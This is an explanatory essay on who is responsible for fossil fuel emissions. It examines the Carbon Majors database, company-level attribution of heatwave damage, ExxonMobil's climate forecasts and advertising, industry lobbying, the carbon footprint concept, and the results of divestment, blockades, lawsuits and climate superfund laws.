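Engel-Di Mauro's strongest example is Cuba, which he calls "the most environmentally sustainable country on Earth". Its government at first promoted heavily mechanised farming. When Soviet aid ended, the economy shrank by about a third in three years, and fuel and fertiliser ran short. Cuban farmers turned to oxen, compost and city gardens. Engel-Di Mauro argues that hardship alone doesn't explain this, since other governments under siege have dropped environmental protection.

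Cubans emit about 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide each, roughly half the world average in the United Nations' *CO2 emission estimates* (2024). They live about as long as people in some much richer countries. But Cuba still gets most of its electricity from oil, and its national grid has collapsed several times since October 2024. Costa Rica, which is capitalist, emits even less per person, and its people live longer.

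China's history seems to support the anti-capitalists only in part. The country emitted about 1.5 tonnes per person in 1978, when market reforms began, and now emits more than 8. Malm blames the surge after 2000 on companies that moved their factories there for cheap labour. Exports did account for about a third of China's emissions in 2005, but most of the rest came from making things for use in China, including steel and cement for its cities and railways.

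The Chinese state still owns most of the country's coal mines and coal power stations. When coal prices soared in 2021, many of the stations lost money on every unit of electricity they sold, and the government pressed them to keep running. But China also makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels, mostly in private companies with state support.

State-owned power companies have also built many of China's wind and solar farms. A soft budget constraint can help here, because a company that doesn't need a normal return can build solar farms that the private investors Christophers describes would refuse, though it can just as easily build coal plants that nobody needs.

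## Are a few companies responsible for most emissions?

Most statistics assign emissions to the country where people burn the fuel. In *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions* (2013), Richard Heede assigned them to the fuel's producer instead. He called the largest producers of coal, oil, gas and cement the *Carbon Majors*, and the database that grew out of his study has the same name. Campaigners often cite it as proof that a few companies caused climate change, although its largest entry is a state, the Soviet Union.

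### How the database works

Heede collected annual reports and other production records, some from as early as 1854. He multiplied each producer's output by an emission factor, which is the amount of carbon dioxide that a barrel of oil, a cubic foot of gas or a tonne of coal releases when burned. He then added smaller amounts for each producer's own operations.

ExxonMobil's figure for 2023 shows the arithmetic. The output comes from ExxonMobil's *Upstream production data* and the factors from Carbon Majors' *Methodology*.

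| Source | Output per day | Emission factor | Emissions in 2023 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and other liquids | 2.449 million barrels | 371.4 kg per barrel | 332 |
| Natural gas | 7.734 billion cubic feet | 53.4 kg per thousand cubic feet | 151 |
| Flaring, venting, own fuel use and leaked methane | | | 79 |
| Total | | | 562 |

This matches the total that Carbon Majors published. The company's customers released 483 million of the 562 million tonnes, or 86 percent, by burning its fuel in cars, planes, boilers and power stations. Across the whole database, customers released nearly 90 percent of the emissions this way. The factor for oil already deducts about 8 percent for oil that ends up in products such as asphalt and plastic.

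The calculation leaves out oil that ExxonMobil bought from other producers and refined, because that oil is already counted in those producers' totals. When one company buys another, the calculation adds the acquired company's past emissions to the buyer's total. According to Heede's *Supplementary materials* (2013), Chevron's total includes everything that Texaco, Gulf, Getty and Unocal produced before they became part of Chevron.

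Because the same emissions factor applies to every company's barrels, the ranking mostly reflects output. A company can improve its position by selling oilfields, but not much by running them more cleanly. ExxonMobil's output rose by 16 percent in 2024, largely because it bought a rival, Pioneer Natural Resources. The purchase moved emissions from Pioneer's total to ExxonMobil's without adding any to the atmosphere.

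Greenpeace International helped pay for Heede's study, and one of the database's advisers leads a campaign for a treaty against fossil fuels. These ties are little reason to doubt the arithmetic, which anyone can repeat from public records. Heede's totals for oil, gas and coal also came within about 3 percent of independent estimates. His decision to attribute customers' emissions to the producers is the debatable step.

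### From 90 producers to 32

Heede traced to 90 producers 63 percent of the world's industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010. Fifty were investor-owned companies, 31 were state-owned companies, and nine were current or former planned economies whose output he counted as a whole. Each of the three groups accounted for about a third of the total. Half of the emissions occurred in 1986 or later.

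The think tank InfluenceMap relaunched the database in 2024. Carbon Majors (2024) covered 122 producers. The next edition covered 180, partly because InfluenceMap had divided China's coal output among individual companies.

The January 2026 update traced half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 2024 to 32 companies. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports that the number was 36 a year earlier and 38 five years earlier. State-controlled companies accounted for 57 percent of the world total, according to *32 Fossil Fuel Companies Responsible for Half of Global CO2 Emissions* (2026). The five largest of them, led by Saudi Aramco and Coal India, produced 18 percent. The five largest investor-owned companies (ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, ConocoPhillips and BP) produced 5.5 percent.

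The fall from 38 to 32 companies is weak evidence that power over emissions is becoming more concentrated, since mergers like ExxonMobil's also reduce the number. The number also depends on what counts as one company. The Chinese government controls several of the 32, and counting those as a single producer would make the number smaller.

### "100 companies, 71 percent"

The popular claim that 100 companies cause 71 percent of emissions comes from a 2017 edition of the database. Paul Griffin wrote the report for CDP, which collects environmental data from companies. The Orfalea Center's *Who Are the So-Called Carbon Majors?* describes it as covering 100 fossil fuel producers. Griffin linked those producers to 71 percent of *industrial* greenhouse gas emissions since 1988. He counted the whole Chinese coal industry among the companies, and it alone accounted for about 14 percent.

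The word "industrial" makes a large difference because it leaves out deforestation and most farming. In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) estimate that 180 producers account for 75 percent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement since 1850, somewhat above the database's own figure of 69 percent. The producers' share falls to 57 percent when all the carbon dioxide people have released is counted, including from clearing land. When other gases and sources are also included, the producers account for 0.67°C of the 1.30°C of warming by 2023, or about half.

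The 71 percent includes emissions from fuel that the companies' customers burn, so it is a more serious mistake to conclude that everyone else is responsible for only the remaining 29 percent. When a driver burns a tank of petrol, the carbon dioxide counts towards both the driver's footprint and the oil company's total. If the driver switches to a bicycle, both fall. So the 71 percent figure isn't evidence that what consumers do makes no difference.

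Emissions also look concentrated at other points in the fossil fuel supply chain. People and businesses in China, the United States and India burn more than half of the world's fossil fuel, measured by the carbon dioxide it emits. By that count, three governments could do as much to cut emissions as the 32 companies.

### Who is responsible, the seller or the buyer?

Heede argued that producers share responsibility because they extracted and sold the fuel and grew rich from it. Some also worked against laws that would have reduced its sale. The climate treaties put most of the burden on rich countries, but he noted that producers in Saudi Arabia, Iran, Venezuela and other countries outside that group had profited too. Many producers also have the money and engineering skill to help fix the problem.

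Customers chose to buy the fuel and benefited from it, which is the obvious objection to holding the companies responsible. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, accept that fossil fuels brought immense prosperity. But they point out that customers have already paid the companies for that benefit, and that a manufacturer who fails to warn of a medicine's side effects isn't excused because the medicine is useful. The comparison is strongest for the years when companies understood the danger better than their customers did, and weaker for fuel sold today, when nearly every buyer has heard of climate change.

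Buyers also differ in how much choice they have. A commuter in a town without buses can't easily stop buying petrol, while a power company choosing between a coal plant and a wind farm makes a decision much like an oil company's.

Producers can also argue in their defence that if they had left their oil in the ground, somebody else would have sold more. This is partly true. When one company withholds oil, the price rises, so other producers pump more and customers use less. Suppose a 1 percent rise in price makes customers buy 0.3 percent less and other producers supply 0.2 percent more. Each barrel withheld then reduces consumption by 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 barrels, and rivals replace the other 0.4. In a 2014 study of the proposed Keystone XL pipeline from Canada, Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus also estimated that each extra barrel produced because of the pipeline would raise world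 consumption by about 0.6 barrels.

So a producer can fairly claim that selling less oil would have prevented only part of the emissions from that oil, but not that it would have prevented none. The defence also fails if all the large producers use it, because nobody could have replaced the oil if they had all held back. And it doesn't excuse lobbying, because a company that helps to defeat a fuel tax increases its rivals' sales as well as its own.

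The dispute over who is responsible matters much less for a carbon price than for deciding who should pay for past damage. A charge of $20 a tonne raises the price of petrol by about the same amount whether a government collects it at the refinery or at the pump.

### Tracing heat damage to individual companies

Plaintiffs and lawmakers already use the database to seek such payments. In many courts, a plaintiff must show that an injury would not have happened without the defendant's actions. Callahan and Mankin tried to establish this link for extreme heat.

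They ran a simple climate model more than 1,000 times with the world's actual emissions, and again without one company's emissions. Removing Chevron's emissions reduced warming by 2020 by about 0.025°C, out of a total of more than 1°C. They then used 80 simulations from more detailed models to estimate how much this warming had heated each region's five hottest days of the year. Finally, they applied an estimate of how such heat affects economic growth. A tropical region loses more than one percentage point of growth in a year when those days are 1°C hotter, while the effect in temperate regions is modest. They allowed for economies to recover within two or three years.

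"Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability" estimated that extreme heat caused by the emissions of 111 producers cost the world $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90 percent range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Investor-owned and state-owned companies were each responsible for about half. Chevron's share was $1.98 trillion, with a range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion, and Saudi Aramco's was slightly larger.

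The estimated range for a single heatwave can include no harm at all. For the Russian heatwave of 2010, Chevron's estimated effect runs from a loss of $7.7 billion to a gain of $1 billion. The damage also depends on when the counting starts, and climate science can't determine which date is fair. A producer of 5 percent of the world's emissions is responsible for $4.2 trillion if a court counts from 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it counts from 1990, around the time scientists reached a consensus on climate change.

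When Callahan and Mankin removed Chevron's emissions, they also kept the rest of the oil trade the same, so rivals didn't replace any of Chevron's oil. Losses in their model are nearly proportional to emissions, so if rivals had replaced 40 percent of the oil, as in the example above, Chevron could have prevented closer to $1.2 trillion in damage by never producing it. They didn't subtract the benefits of the energy either.

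Quilcaille and colleagues studied 213 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023 listed in a disaster database. They estimated how global warming had changed the probability and temperature of each, then divided the effect among 180 producers and all other causes. The producers together contributed about half of the increase in temperature.

News reports concentrated on the more dramatic finding that each producer's emissions alone were enough to make some of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely than in the preindustrial climate. The number of such heatwaves ranges from 16 for the smallest producer, the Russian coal company Elgaugol, to 53 for the Soviet Union.

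A small company can have such an effect because some of these heatwaves were almost impossible before. An event that goes from happening once in ten billion years to once in a million years becomes 10,000 times more likely, but nobody should expect to see it. The same heatwaves are also counted for more than one producer. If each of 180 producers accounts for at least 16 heatwaves, the total is at least 2,880, although there were only 213.

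The temperature figures are easier to interpret. Carbon Brief's *Study links world’s top oil and gas firms* reports that Saudi Aramco's emissions made the heatwaves 0.04°C hotter on average, out of the 1.7°C that climate change added in total.

The probabilities are also very uncertain because extreme heatwaves are rare. The central estimate is that climate change made the US part of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave more than 10,000 times as likely, but the lower bound is seven times. Only nine of the 226 heatwaves originally on the list were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, where many go unrecorded.

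### Which diagnosis do the figures support?

Thirty-two companies are easier to name than billions of customers, and Heede hoped this would make the companies easier to pressure. He had in mind the lawsuits and shareholder campaigns against tobacco companies. But such pressure works mainly on investor-owned companies, which accounted for only 24 percent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 2023. Between 2015 and 2022, emissions from investor-owned companies' coal fell 28 percent, while emissions from state-owned companies' coal rose 29 percent.

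These figures are strong evidence against the idea that a handful of private oil companies produce most of the world's emissions, but much weaker evidence against the anti-capitalist diagnosis. In Malm's history, fossil capital began with mill owners who bought coal, and Heede's method would have assigned their emissions to the mines. Similarly, a state-owned mine in China may supply a power station that serves private factories, but the database records only who owns the mine. Some state-owned companies also behave much like private ones. Saudi Aramco has sold shares to the public and pays large dividends, though most of the money goes to the Saudi state.

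The figures don't settle the argument over free-riding either. Producers would have a reason to free-ride even if an agreement involved only a few dozen of them rather than nearly 200 countries, because when some cut their output, the price rises and the others earn more by expanding. Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, have often exceeded their agreed quotas, even though the quotas are meant to make them richer.

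The data best fit a distributive conflict that crosses borders. Gilliver reports in *‘Wrong side of history’* that 17 of the 20 companies with the largest emissions in 2024 belonged to countries that opposed a plan for phasing out fossil fuels at the 2025 UN climate conference. This doesn't prove that ownership determined those countries' positions, since China and India also burn a lot of coal at home and want to keep electricity cheap. But where the state owns the oilfields, the company doesn't need to lobby the government to protect them. Iraq's government, for example, gets about nine-tenths of its revenue from oil.

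## Did the industry mislead the public and shift blame to individuals?

Investor-owned oil companies produce a modest share of the world's emissions, but they could still have done a lot of harm by persuading voters and governments not to act. Critics accuse them of casting doubt on climate science and later of encouraging people to blame themselves. The best-documented case is Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil.

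### What Exxon's scientists predicted

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collects every known forecast of global temperature that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. The 16 forecasts appeared in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academic partners, and the other four from outside research.

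They compared each forecast with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. The forecasts averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C average of 18 forecasts by academic and government scientists. Ten of the 16, or 63 percent, matched the actual warming rate within the margin of error. Correcting for wrong guesses about future greenhouse gas levels raised the share to 75 percent. Without that correction, counting each graph or table only once raised it to 83 percent.

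A forecast with a wide margin of error passes this test more easily, so they also gave each forecast a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. If a forecast missed by 0.1°C and "no warming" would have missed by 0.5°C, the score is 80 percent. The company's own models averaged 72 percent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

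Exxon therefore knew about as much as independent scientists did, but not more. It marked a 1982 briefing containing one of the forecasts as proprietary, whereas some AI companies publicise the risks of their own products. But Exxon published much of its research, and governments had similar forecasts from other scientists. ExxonMobil has complained that critics accuse it of suppressing its research. Supran and Oreskes replied in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) that they had never said so. They accuse the company of telling the public something different from what its scientists had concluded.

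### What the company told the public

From 1972, Mobil regularly bought advertisements that looked like editorials on the opinion page of the New York Times, and ExxonMobil continued the practice. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared these advertisements with research papers, internal memos and other company documents, 187 in all. They recorded whether each document accepted that climate change is real and human-caused. In 2020 they added more advertisements. The table covers only documents that took a position.

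| Type of document | Number taking a position | Share accepting human-caused climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers, 1982–2014 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents, 1977–2002 | 20 | 80% |
| Newspaper advertisements, 1989–2004 | 39 | 21% |

Of the 39 advertisements, 28 expressed doubt. One from 2000 said that climate models were "not yet capable of predicting Earth's global climate". Rex Tillerson, then chief executive, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because "the models simply are not that good". In 1982, Exxon had forecast a difference of 1.3°C.

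Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, gave the company's response in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), objecting that the study covered less than 3 percent of the available advertisements. Supran and Oreskes answered in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020) that most of the other advertisements had nothing to do with climate. In the original sample, 81 percent of the advertisements expressed doubt and 12 percent accepted the science. Their larger sample was somewhat less one-sided but supports the same conclusion.

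Swarup's better objection was that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. The internal documents came mainly from Exxon, but 16 of the 28 advertisements expressing doubt appeared before 2000, when Mobil was paying for them. Mobil didn't contradict itself by disagreeing with a competitor's scientists in those advertisements.

Supran and Oreskes replied that Mobil had known about the danger too. A 1983 Mobil report said that doubling carbon dioxide might warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C, and that public concern could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. ExxonMobil also kept running advertisements after the merger, and it can't attribute those to a different company. The sample is small, but 12 of the 16 that took a position between 2000 and 2004 expressed doubt, while ExxonMobil's scientists were publishing papers that treated human-caused warming as real.

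Both sides have a stake in the dispute. ExxonMobil paid for a critical review that Swarup cited, and Supran and Oreskes have advised on some of the lawsuits American cities and states have based on this kind of evidence. But according to Supran and Oreskes, the company has not challenged their classification of any of the 187 documents.

### The Global Climate Coalition

Companies also lobbied together through the Global Climate Coalition, which the National Association of Manufacturers, an American business group, set up in 1989 to oppose mandatory emissions cuts. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs the coalition's history from tax records, testimony to Congress, internal files and interviews. The coalition had 79 members at its peak in 1991. Electricity companies and the coal, steel and railway industries made up about 45 percent of its membership on average, and oil and gas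 companies only 15 percent.

The coalition argued that the science was uncertain, that emissions cuts would damage the economy, and that developing countries should have to make cuts too. Its argument about science was the least successful. In December 1995, its scientific advisers told it that nearly all of climate sceptics' arguments were false. The coalition kept calling the science uncertain, and took part in an attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of an IPCC chapter that found evidence of human influence on the climate. Governments endorsed the IPCC's report anyway, and BP left the coalition in October 1996.

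The coalition did better with its arguments about cost and fairness. It helped Senators Byrd and Hagel gather support for their 1997 resolution, then joined other trade associations in a $13 million advertising campaign against the Kyoto treaty, with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work." Companies that opposed *any* mandatory cuts had been complaining about developing countries since 1990. This history supports Aklin and Mildenberger's view that the resolution was about domestic politics.

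Nobody knows exactly how much influence the coalition had. According to White House notes for a June 2001 meeting with its members, President Bush had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". But officials tend to flatter their guests, and lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their success.

The coalition spent only about $8.3 million between 1994 and 2001, not counting the joint advertising campaign. Olson's theory helps explain how it achieved so much with so little money, because a few dozen companies with a lot to lose can organise more easily than millions of people who would each gain a little. Even so, the companies were reluctant to pay for another campaign once the Senate vote seemed to have blocked the treaty.

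### Who invented the carbon footprint?

A person's *carbon footprint* is the greenhouse gas emitted by making and using everything the person consumes. Many people believe that an oil company invented the idea. Science Norway, for example, quotes a researcher saying that BP "first introduced the term".

The idea of a carbon footprint comes from academic research. In the early 1990s, William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel of the University of British Columbia developed the ecological footprint, which estimates how much land a population needs to supply its resources and absorb its waste. Researchers at the Oxford English Dictionary traced the term "carbon footprint" to a 1999 issue of the BBC's *Vegetarian Good Food* magazine, according to *25 years counting ‘carbon footprints’* (2024).

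But BP did a lot to popularize the term. In 2004 it launched a calculator that let people estimate their own footprints. *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) reports that BP promoted the idea from 2004 to 2006 as part of an American advertising campaign that cost more than $100 million a year. The campaign's slogan was "beyond petroleum", although BP still made most of its money from oil and gas. According to OpenMind, BP told consumers to go on a "low-carbon diet".

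Others besides BP spread this message. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) ended with a list of things viewers could do, and the British government launched its own carbon calculator in 2007. Environmentalists had been giving similar advice long before BP did. *50 Simple Things You Can Do to Save the Earth* was a US bestseller in 1990.

Calculating a carbon footprint can also be useful, whatever BP's motives were, because it shows people that one long flight causes far more emissions than a year's worth of plastic bags. But it treats the local power station and the lack of a bus service as fixed, when voters might be able to change both.

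### Blaming demand

ExxonMobil also directed attention to consumers. Supran and Oreskes used software to compare the language of 76 of its advertisements with that of 32 internal documents and 72 research papers. The word "demand" was about four times as common in the advertisements as in the internal documents (40 uses in about 34,000 words, compared with 21 in about 70,000). "Fossil fuel" was nearly eight times as common in the internal documents.

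Company scientists wrote that burning fossil fuels was adding carbon dioxide to the air. But company advertisements tended to say that growing demand for energy was raising emissions, and that oil and gas companies were meeting this demand. One advertisement from 2007 advised readers to improve their cars' mileage and check their home's emissions with an online calculator.

The company also began using the word "risk" much more often, with 46 uses in ExxonMobil's advertisements compared with three in Mobil's. Supran and Oreskes argue that this allowed the company to sound concerned about climate change without admitting that it was already happening. They compare this to how a tobacco company trained its staff to call smoking a "risk factor" but not a "proven cause" of disease.

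This evidence is weaker than the evidence about doubt. A scientist's memo about carbon dioxide will naturally mention fossil fuels more often than an advertisement for the public does, so some of the difference may not be due to strategy. Supran and Oreskes accept that consumer demand is part of the problem, but they object that the advertisements left out the industry's lobbying against policies that would have given consumers more alternatives.

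### Did the messages work?

Experiments show that casting doubt on scientific agreement can change what people believe. In 2017, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some Americans that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. When the researchers also showed people a petition claiming that thousands of scientists disagreed, the gain disappeared.

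Talking about consumers would help oil companies only if it made people less willing to support taxes and regulation. Seth Werfel (2017) tested this in Japan, where households had been saving electricity since the Fukushima nuclear accident. In experiments with more than 14,000 people, those he asked to report their energy-saving actions were less likely to support a higher carbon tax than those he did not ask. The effect was larger among people who had done more, perhaps because they felt households were already making enough progress.

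David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found something similar in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019). A *nudge* steers people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives or changing their prices much. Here, it was a plan to give households green electricity unless they opted out. In six experiments, people were less likely to support a carbon tax if they also heard about this plan, even though they could support both. The researchers could remove the effect by explaining how little the nudge would achieve and making the tax seem less costly.

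Supran and Oreskes cite an experiment by Risa Palm and colleagues (2020) as evidence that focusing on individuals protects the industry. Americans who read advice about changing their behaviour became less willing to vote for candidates who favoured climate action. But they also became less willing to change their behaviour and less trusting of climate scientists. The readers seem to have resented the advice rather than decided that small steps were enough.

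Other researchers have found that encouraging personal action does little or no harm to support for climate policy. Alexander Maki and colleagues (2019) combined the results of many experiments and found that getting people to take one environmental action had almost no effect, on average, on their support for environmental policy. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber (2021) found that focusing on personal behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. In surveys, people who shop with the environment in mind also tend to be more politically active, though this may only be because people who care about the environment do both.

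These results may be compatible. Werfel's subjects had just listed what they had already done, and Hagmann's had just heard about a painless alternative to the tax. Both groups had a reason to think a tax was less necessary. Someone who starts cycling to work without believing it solves the problem has no such reason, and may come to care more about climate change.

A large carbon footprint can also make a climate advocate easier to attack. Attari, Weber and David Krantz found that people were less willing to support policies recommended by a climate researcher after learning that the researcher had a large carbon footprint. Opponents of climate policy could therefore weaken support for it by publicising activists' flights.

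None of these experiments tested BP's campaign. They mostly measured what people said shortly after reading a message or answering a question, but the campaign ran for years alongside many others. The focus on individuals could plausibly have weakened support for climate policy, but the evidence doesn't show a large effect.

### What deception explains

Deception probably caused the most delay in the United States, where opponents of climate policy kept the country out of the Kyoto Protocol and prevented a national carbon price. American resistance also affected other countries, since the government had insisted on keeping binding cuts out of the 1992 framework convention, as the coalition wanted.

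The effect of industry lobbying on emissions is harder to estimate. Between 1990 and 2023, greenhouse gas emissions fell by more than a third in the European Union but by only about 5 percent in the United States. Much of this gap comes from population growth, which was far faster in the United States. Emissions per person fell by roughly 40 percent in the EU and 30 percent in the United States, and the EU's figure includes the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe. Lobbying may account for part of the remaining difference, but so may America's cheap petrol and sprawling suburbs.

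Anti-capitalists can point to how many industries joined the coalition, but BP's early departure suggests that executives had some choice. Most of the large oil companies and carmakers also left over the next few years, partly because of pressure from shareholders and campaigners.

Deception explains much less in countries whose governments accepted the science. China's leaders have long acknowledged that people are causing climate change, but its emissions have more than tripled since 2000. India's have also roughly tripled. Norway has taxed carbon since 1991, and its main political parties accept the science, but its governments have kept licensing new oil and gas fields because they want the money.

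## What did campaigns against the fossil fuel industry achieve?

Besides exposing the industry's deception, many campaigners urged investors to sell fossil fuel shares, blocked pipelines and mines, and sued for damages. In the United States, some also joined a coalition that helped win the largest climate law the country has passed.

### Divestment

American students began pressing their colleges to sell fossil fuel shares around 2011, copying the campaign against apartheid South Africa. CleanTechnica's *Trillions Of Dollars Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2025) reports that 1,667 institutions with $40.76 trillion in assets have since promised to divest at least partly. But Stand.earth, the campaign group that compiled the figure, counts everything those institutions own. A pension fund that holds $100 billion and sells $1 billion of coal shares adds $100 billion to the total.

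When an investor sells a share, another investor buys it, so the company loses no money. The sale can hurt the company only by lowering its share price, so that it must offer a higher return when it next raises money. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated this increase in the return at 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company raising $1 billion would pay about $44,000 more a year.

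The effect is so small because socially conscious investors hold less than 2 percent of American stock market wealth, and the shares they avoid perform much like the rest of the market, so other investors will buy them at a tiny discount. Berk and van Binsbergen think investors holding over 80 percent of the market would have to divest to have a significant effect. Investors who sell also give up their votes at shareholder meetings.

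Refusing to lend to a coal company can hurt it more than selling its shares. Coal companies borrow heavily, usually from banks that know them well, and can't easily find new lenders. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Daniel Green and Boris Vallee (2024) studied banks that had promised to limit lending to coal. These banks had been providing 60 percent of the industry's debt. Companies that had been one standard deviation more dependent on them then borrowed about 20 percent less a year, and their power plants were more likely to close. The version published in 2025 estimates that this cut emissions by 0.62 billion tonnes, roughly what the world's coal releases in two weeks.

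Banks can also reverse their commitments. According to RRI's *Banking on Climate Chaos 2026*, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance collapsed in late 2025, and JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs dropped their commitments not to fund coal. ESG Dive reports that the 65 largest banks provided $906 billion in fossil fuel financing in 2025, 8 percent more than in 2024.

Many campaigners wanted to damage the industry's reputation more than to raise its borrowing costs. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman analysed about 42,000 news articles from 2011 to 2015 and found that milder ideas, such as a carbon tax, gained attention as the divestment campaign spread. The campaign may have helped, but so may governments' preparations for the Paris climate conference in those years.

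### Blocking pipelines and mines

Leah Temper and colleagues, in *Movements Shaping Climate Futures* (2020), found that more than a quarter of contested energy projects were suspended or delayed. Their data can't show how many would have stalled anyway, for instance because the oil price fell. Temper (2021) reports that 278 of the 649 cases were low-carbon projects. These provoked as much conflict as fossil fuel projects, so the same tactics can also delay clean energy.

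Even a successful blockade may leave little oil in the ground. The Dakota Access Pipeline has carried oil out of North Dakota since 2017, despite months of protest near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. *Environmental Consequences of Hydrocarbon Infrastructure Policy* estimates that if a court had stopped the pipeline, 81 percent of the blocked oil would have travelled by rail. Of every 100 barrels blocked, 19 would have stayed in the ground. If rival producers had replaced 40 percent of those, as in the earlier example, the world would have burned only about 11 fewer barrels. Oil trains also pollute the air near the tracks. But the protesters were also defending tribal sovereignty, as Axios notes, which is not counted in this calculation.

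Campaigners' own estimates are much higher. Gizmodo reported in 2021 that the Indigenous Environmental Network and Oil Change International credited 21 Indigenous-led campaigns with stopping or delaying pollution equal to a quarter of annual US and Canadian emissions. The Indigenous Environmental Network concedes in its notes on method that deciding which fights count as won is sometimes subjective. The estimate also includes delayed projects, and a delayed pipeline may still carry its oil later.

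Blockades should work better against lignite, which contains too little energy for its bulk to be worth shipping far. Activists began occupying Germany's Hambach Forest, beside a lignite mine, in 2012. A court halted clearing in 2018, and the national plan to phase out coal later spared the forest. The lignite under the trees will probably stay there, although other European polluters may use some of the emissions permits this frees.

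### Making companies pay

RWE, which runs the Hambach mine, was also the defendant in the best-known European claim for climate damages. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, lives below a lake swollen by melting glaciers. In 2015 he asked a German court to make RWE pay about €17,000, or 0.47 percent of the cost of protecting his city from a flood. He took the percentage from Heede's estimate of RWE's share of industrial emissions.

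The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed his claim in May 2025 because it put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at only about 1 percent. But it held that German property law can, in principle, make a large emitter liable for its share of damage on another continent. Someone whose house is at greater risk could therefore bring a similar claim, though other German courts don't have to follow the ruling.

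More than two dozen American lawsuits against fossil fuel companies were pending, and none had reached trial, when Inside Climate News' *Boulder, Colorado, and Big Oil Prepare for High-Stakes Clash in Supreme Court* appeared. The city and county of Boulder sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 over the cost of adapting to heat and wildfires. The companies argue that only federal law can govern harm from emissions that cross state borders, but Boulder says its case concerns deception, not emissions.

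The US Supreme Court heard the case on 5 October 2026. In *The Supreme Court justices weren't buying some of Big Oil's arguments*, Sanders (2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan likened the case to the tobacco lawsuits of the 1990s, and that Chief Justice John Roberts asked how it differed from other cases the Court had let state courts hear. Sanders writes for an outlet tied to a group that supports the lawsuits. In *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, Ford (2026) thought the outcome was open. The Court had not ruled by early December. It could end nearly all such cases, let them continue, or decide that it's too early to intervene before a trial.

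In 2024, Vermont and New York tried to avoid years of litigation by passing "climate superfund" laws, which bill large fossil fuel producers for past emissions. The laws follow the model of a federal law that makes polluters pay for cleaning up toxic waste. Vermont's Republican governor let the bill become law without signing it because he worried about the state taking on the oil industry alone, according to WTOP's *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026).

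New York's climate Superfund law sought $75 billion from fossil fuel companies over 25 years. On 31 August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Clean Air Act bars the law, according to States Newsroom's *Judge blocks New York's 'climate Superfund' law as other states watch closely* (2026). She also held that billing foreign producers would interfere with foreign policy (Jones Day, *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA*, 2026). That second holding would have excused Saudi Aramco from paying. Two challenges to Vermont's similar law were still undecided in early September, and lawmakers in at least 12 other states had proposed such bills in 2026 without passing one.

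Even if these laws survive, they may not reduce emissions much. They charge companies for fuel already sold. The money could pay for flood defences, but the charge doesn't make the next barrel less profitable. A company might still sell less if it expected to be charged in a similar way for today's sales.

### A treaty to limit production

Campaigners for a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty want governments to stop new coal, oil and gas projects, wind down existing ones and help countries that depend on fossil fuel income. By the end of 2025, 18 countries had backed negotiations for the treaty, most of them small island states. Colombia, a large coal exporter, also backed them, but none of the world's biggest producers did.

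The treaty would face the free-riding problem again, because outsiders could sell more oil at a higher price. Members could prevent this by also using less oil. For example, if members cut only production, by 10 million barrels a day, outsiders might replace 4 million. If members also cut their own consumption by 10 million, the price would stay the same, so outsiders would have no new reason to produce more, and world consumption would fall by the full 10 million. The treaty therefore needs rich countries that burn a lot of oil as well as countries that produce it.

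### From the Green New Deal to the Inflation Reduction Act

In November 2018, members of the Sunrise Movement, an American youth group, occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had just won a seat in Congress, joined them. She and Senator Ed Markey then proposed the *Green New Deal*, a ten-year programme of clean energy, guaranteed jobs, health care and housing. They hoped people who cared little about carbon would support it for the other benefits, a strategy similar to Huber's.

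The main service workers' union endorsed the Green New Deal, but the energy committee of the AFL-CIO, the largest union federation, called it unrealistic and feared its members would lose their jobs. Some environmental justice groups, which represent communities living with pollution, objected that it did not rule out nuclear power and carbon capture. When Republicans forced a Senate vote in March 2019, no senator voted for it, and most Democrats voted "present".

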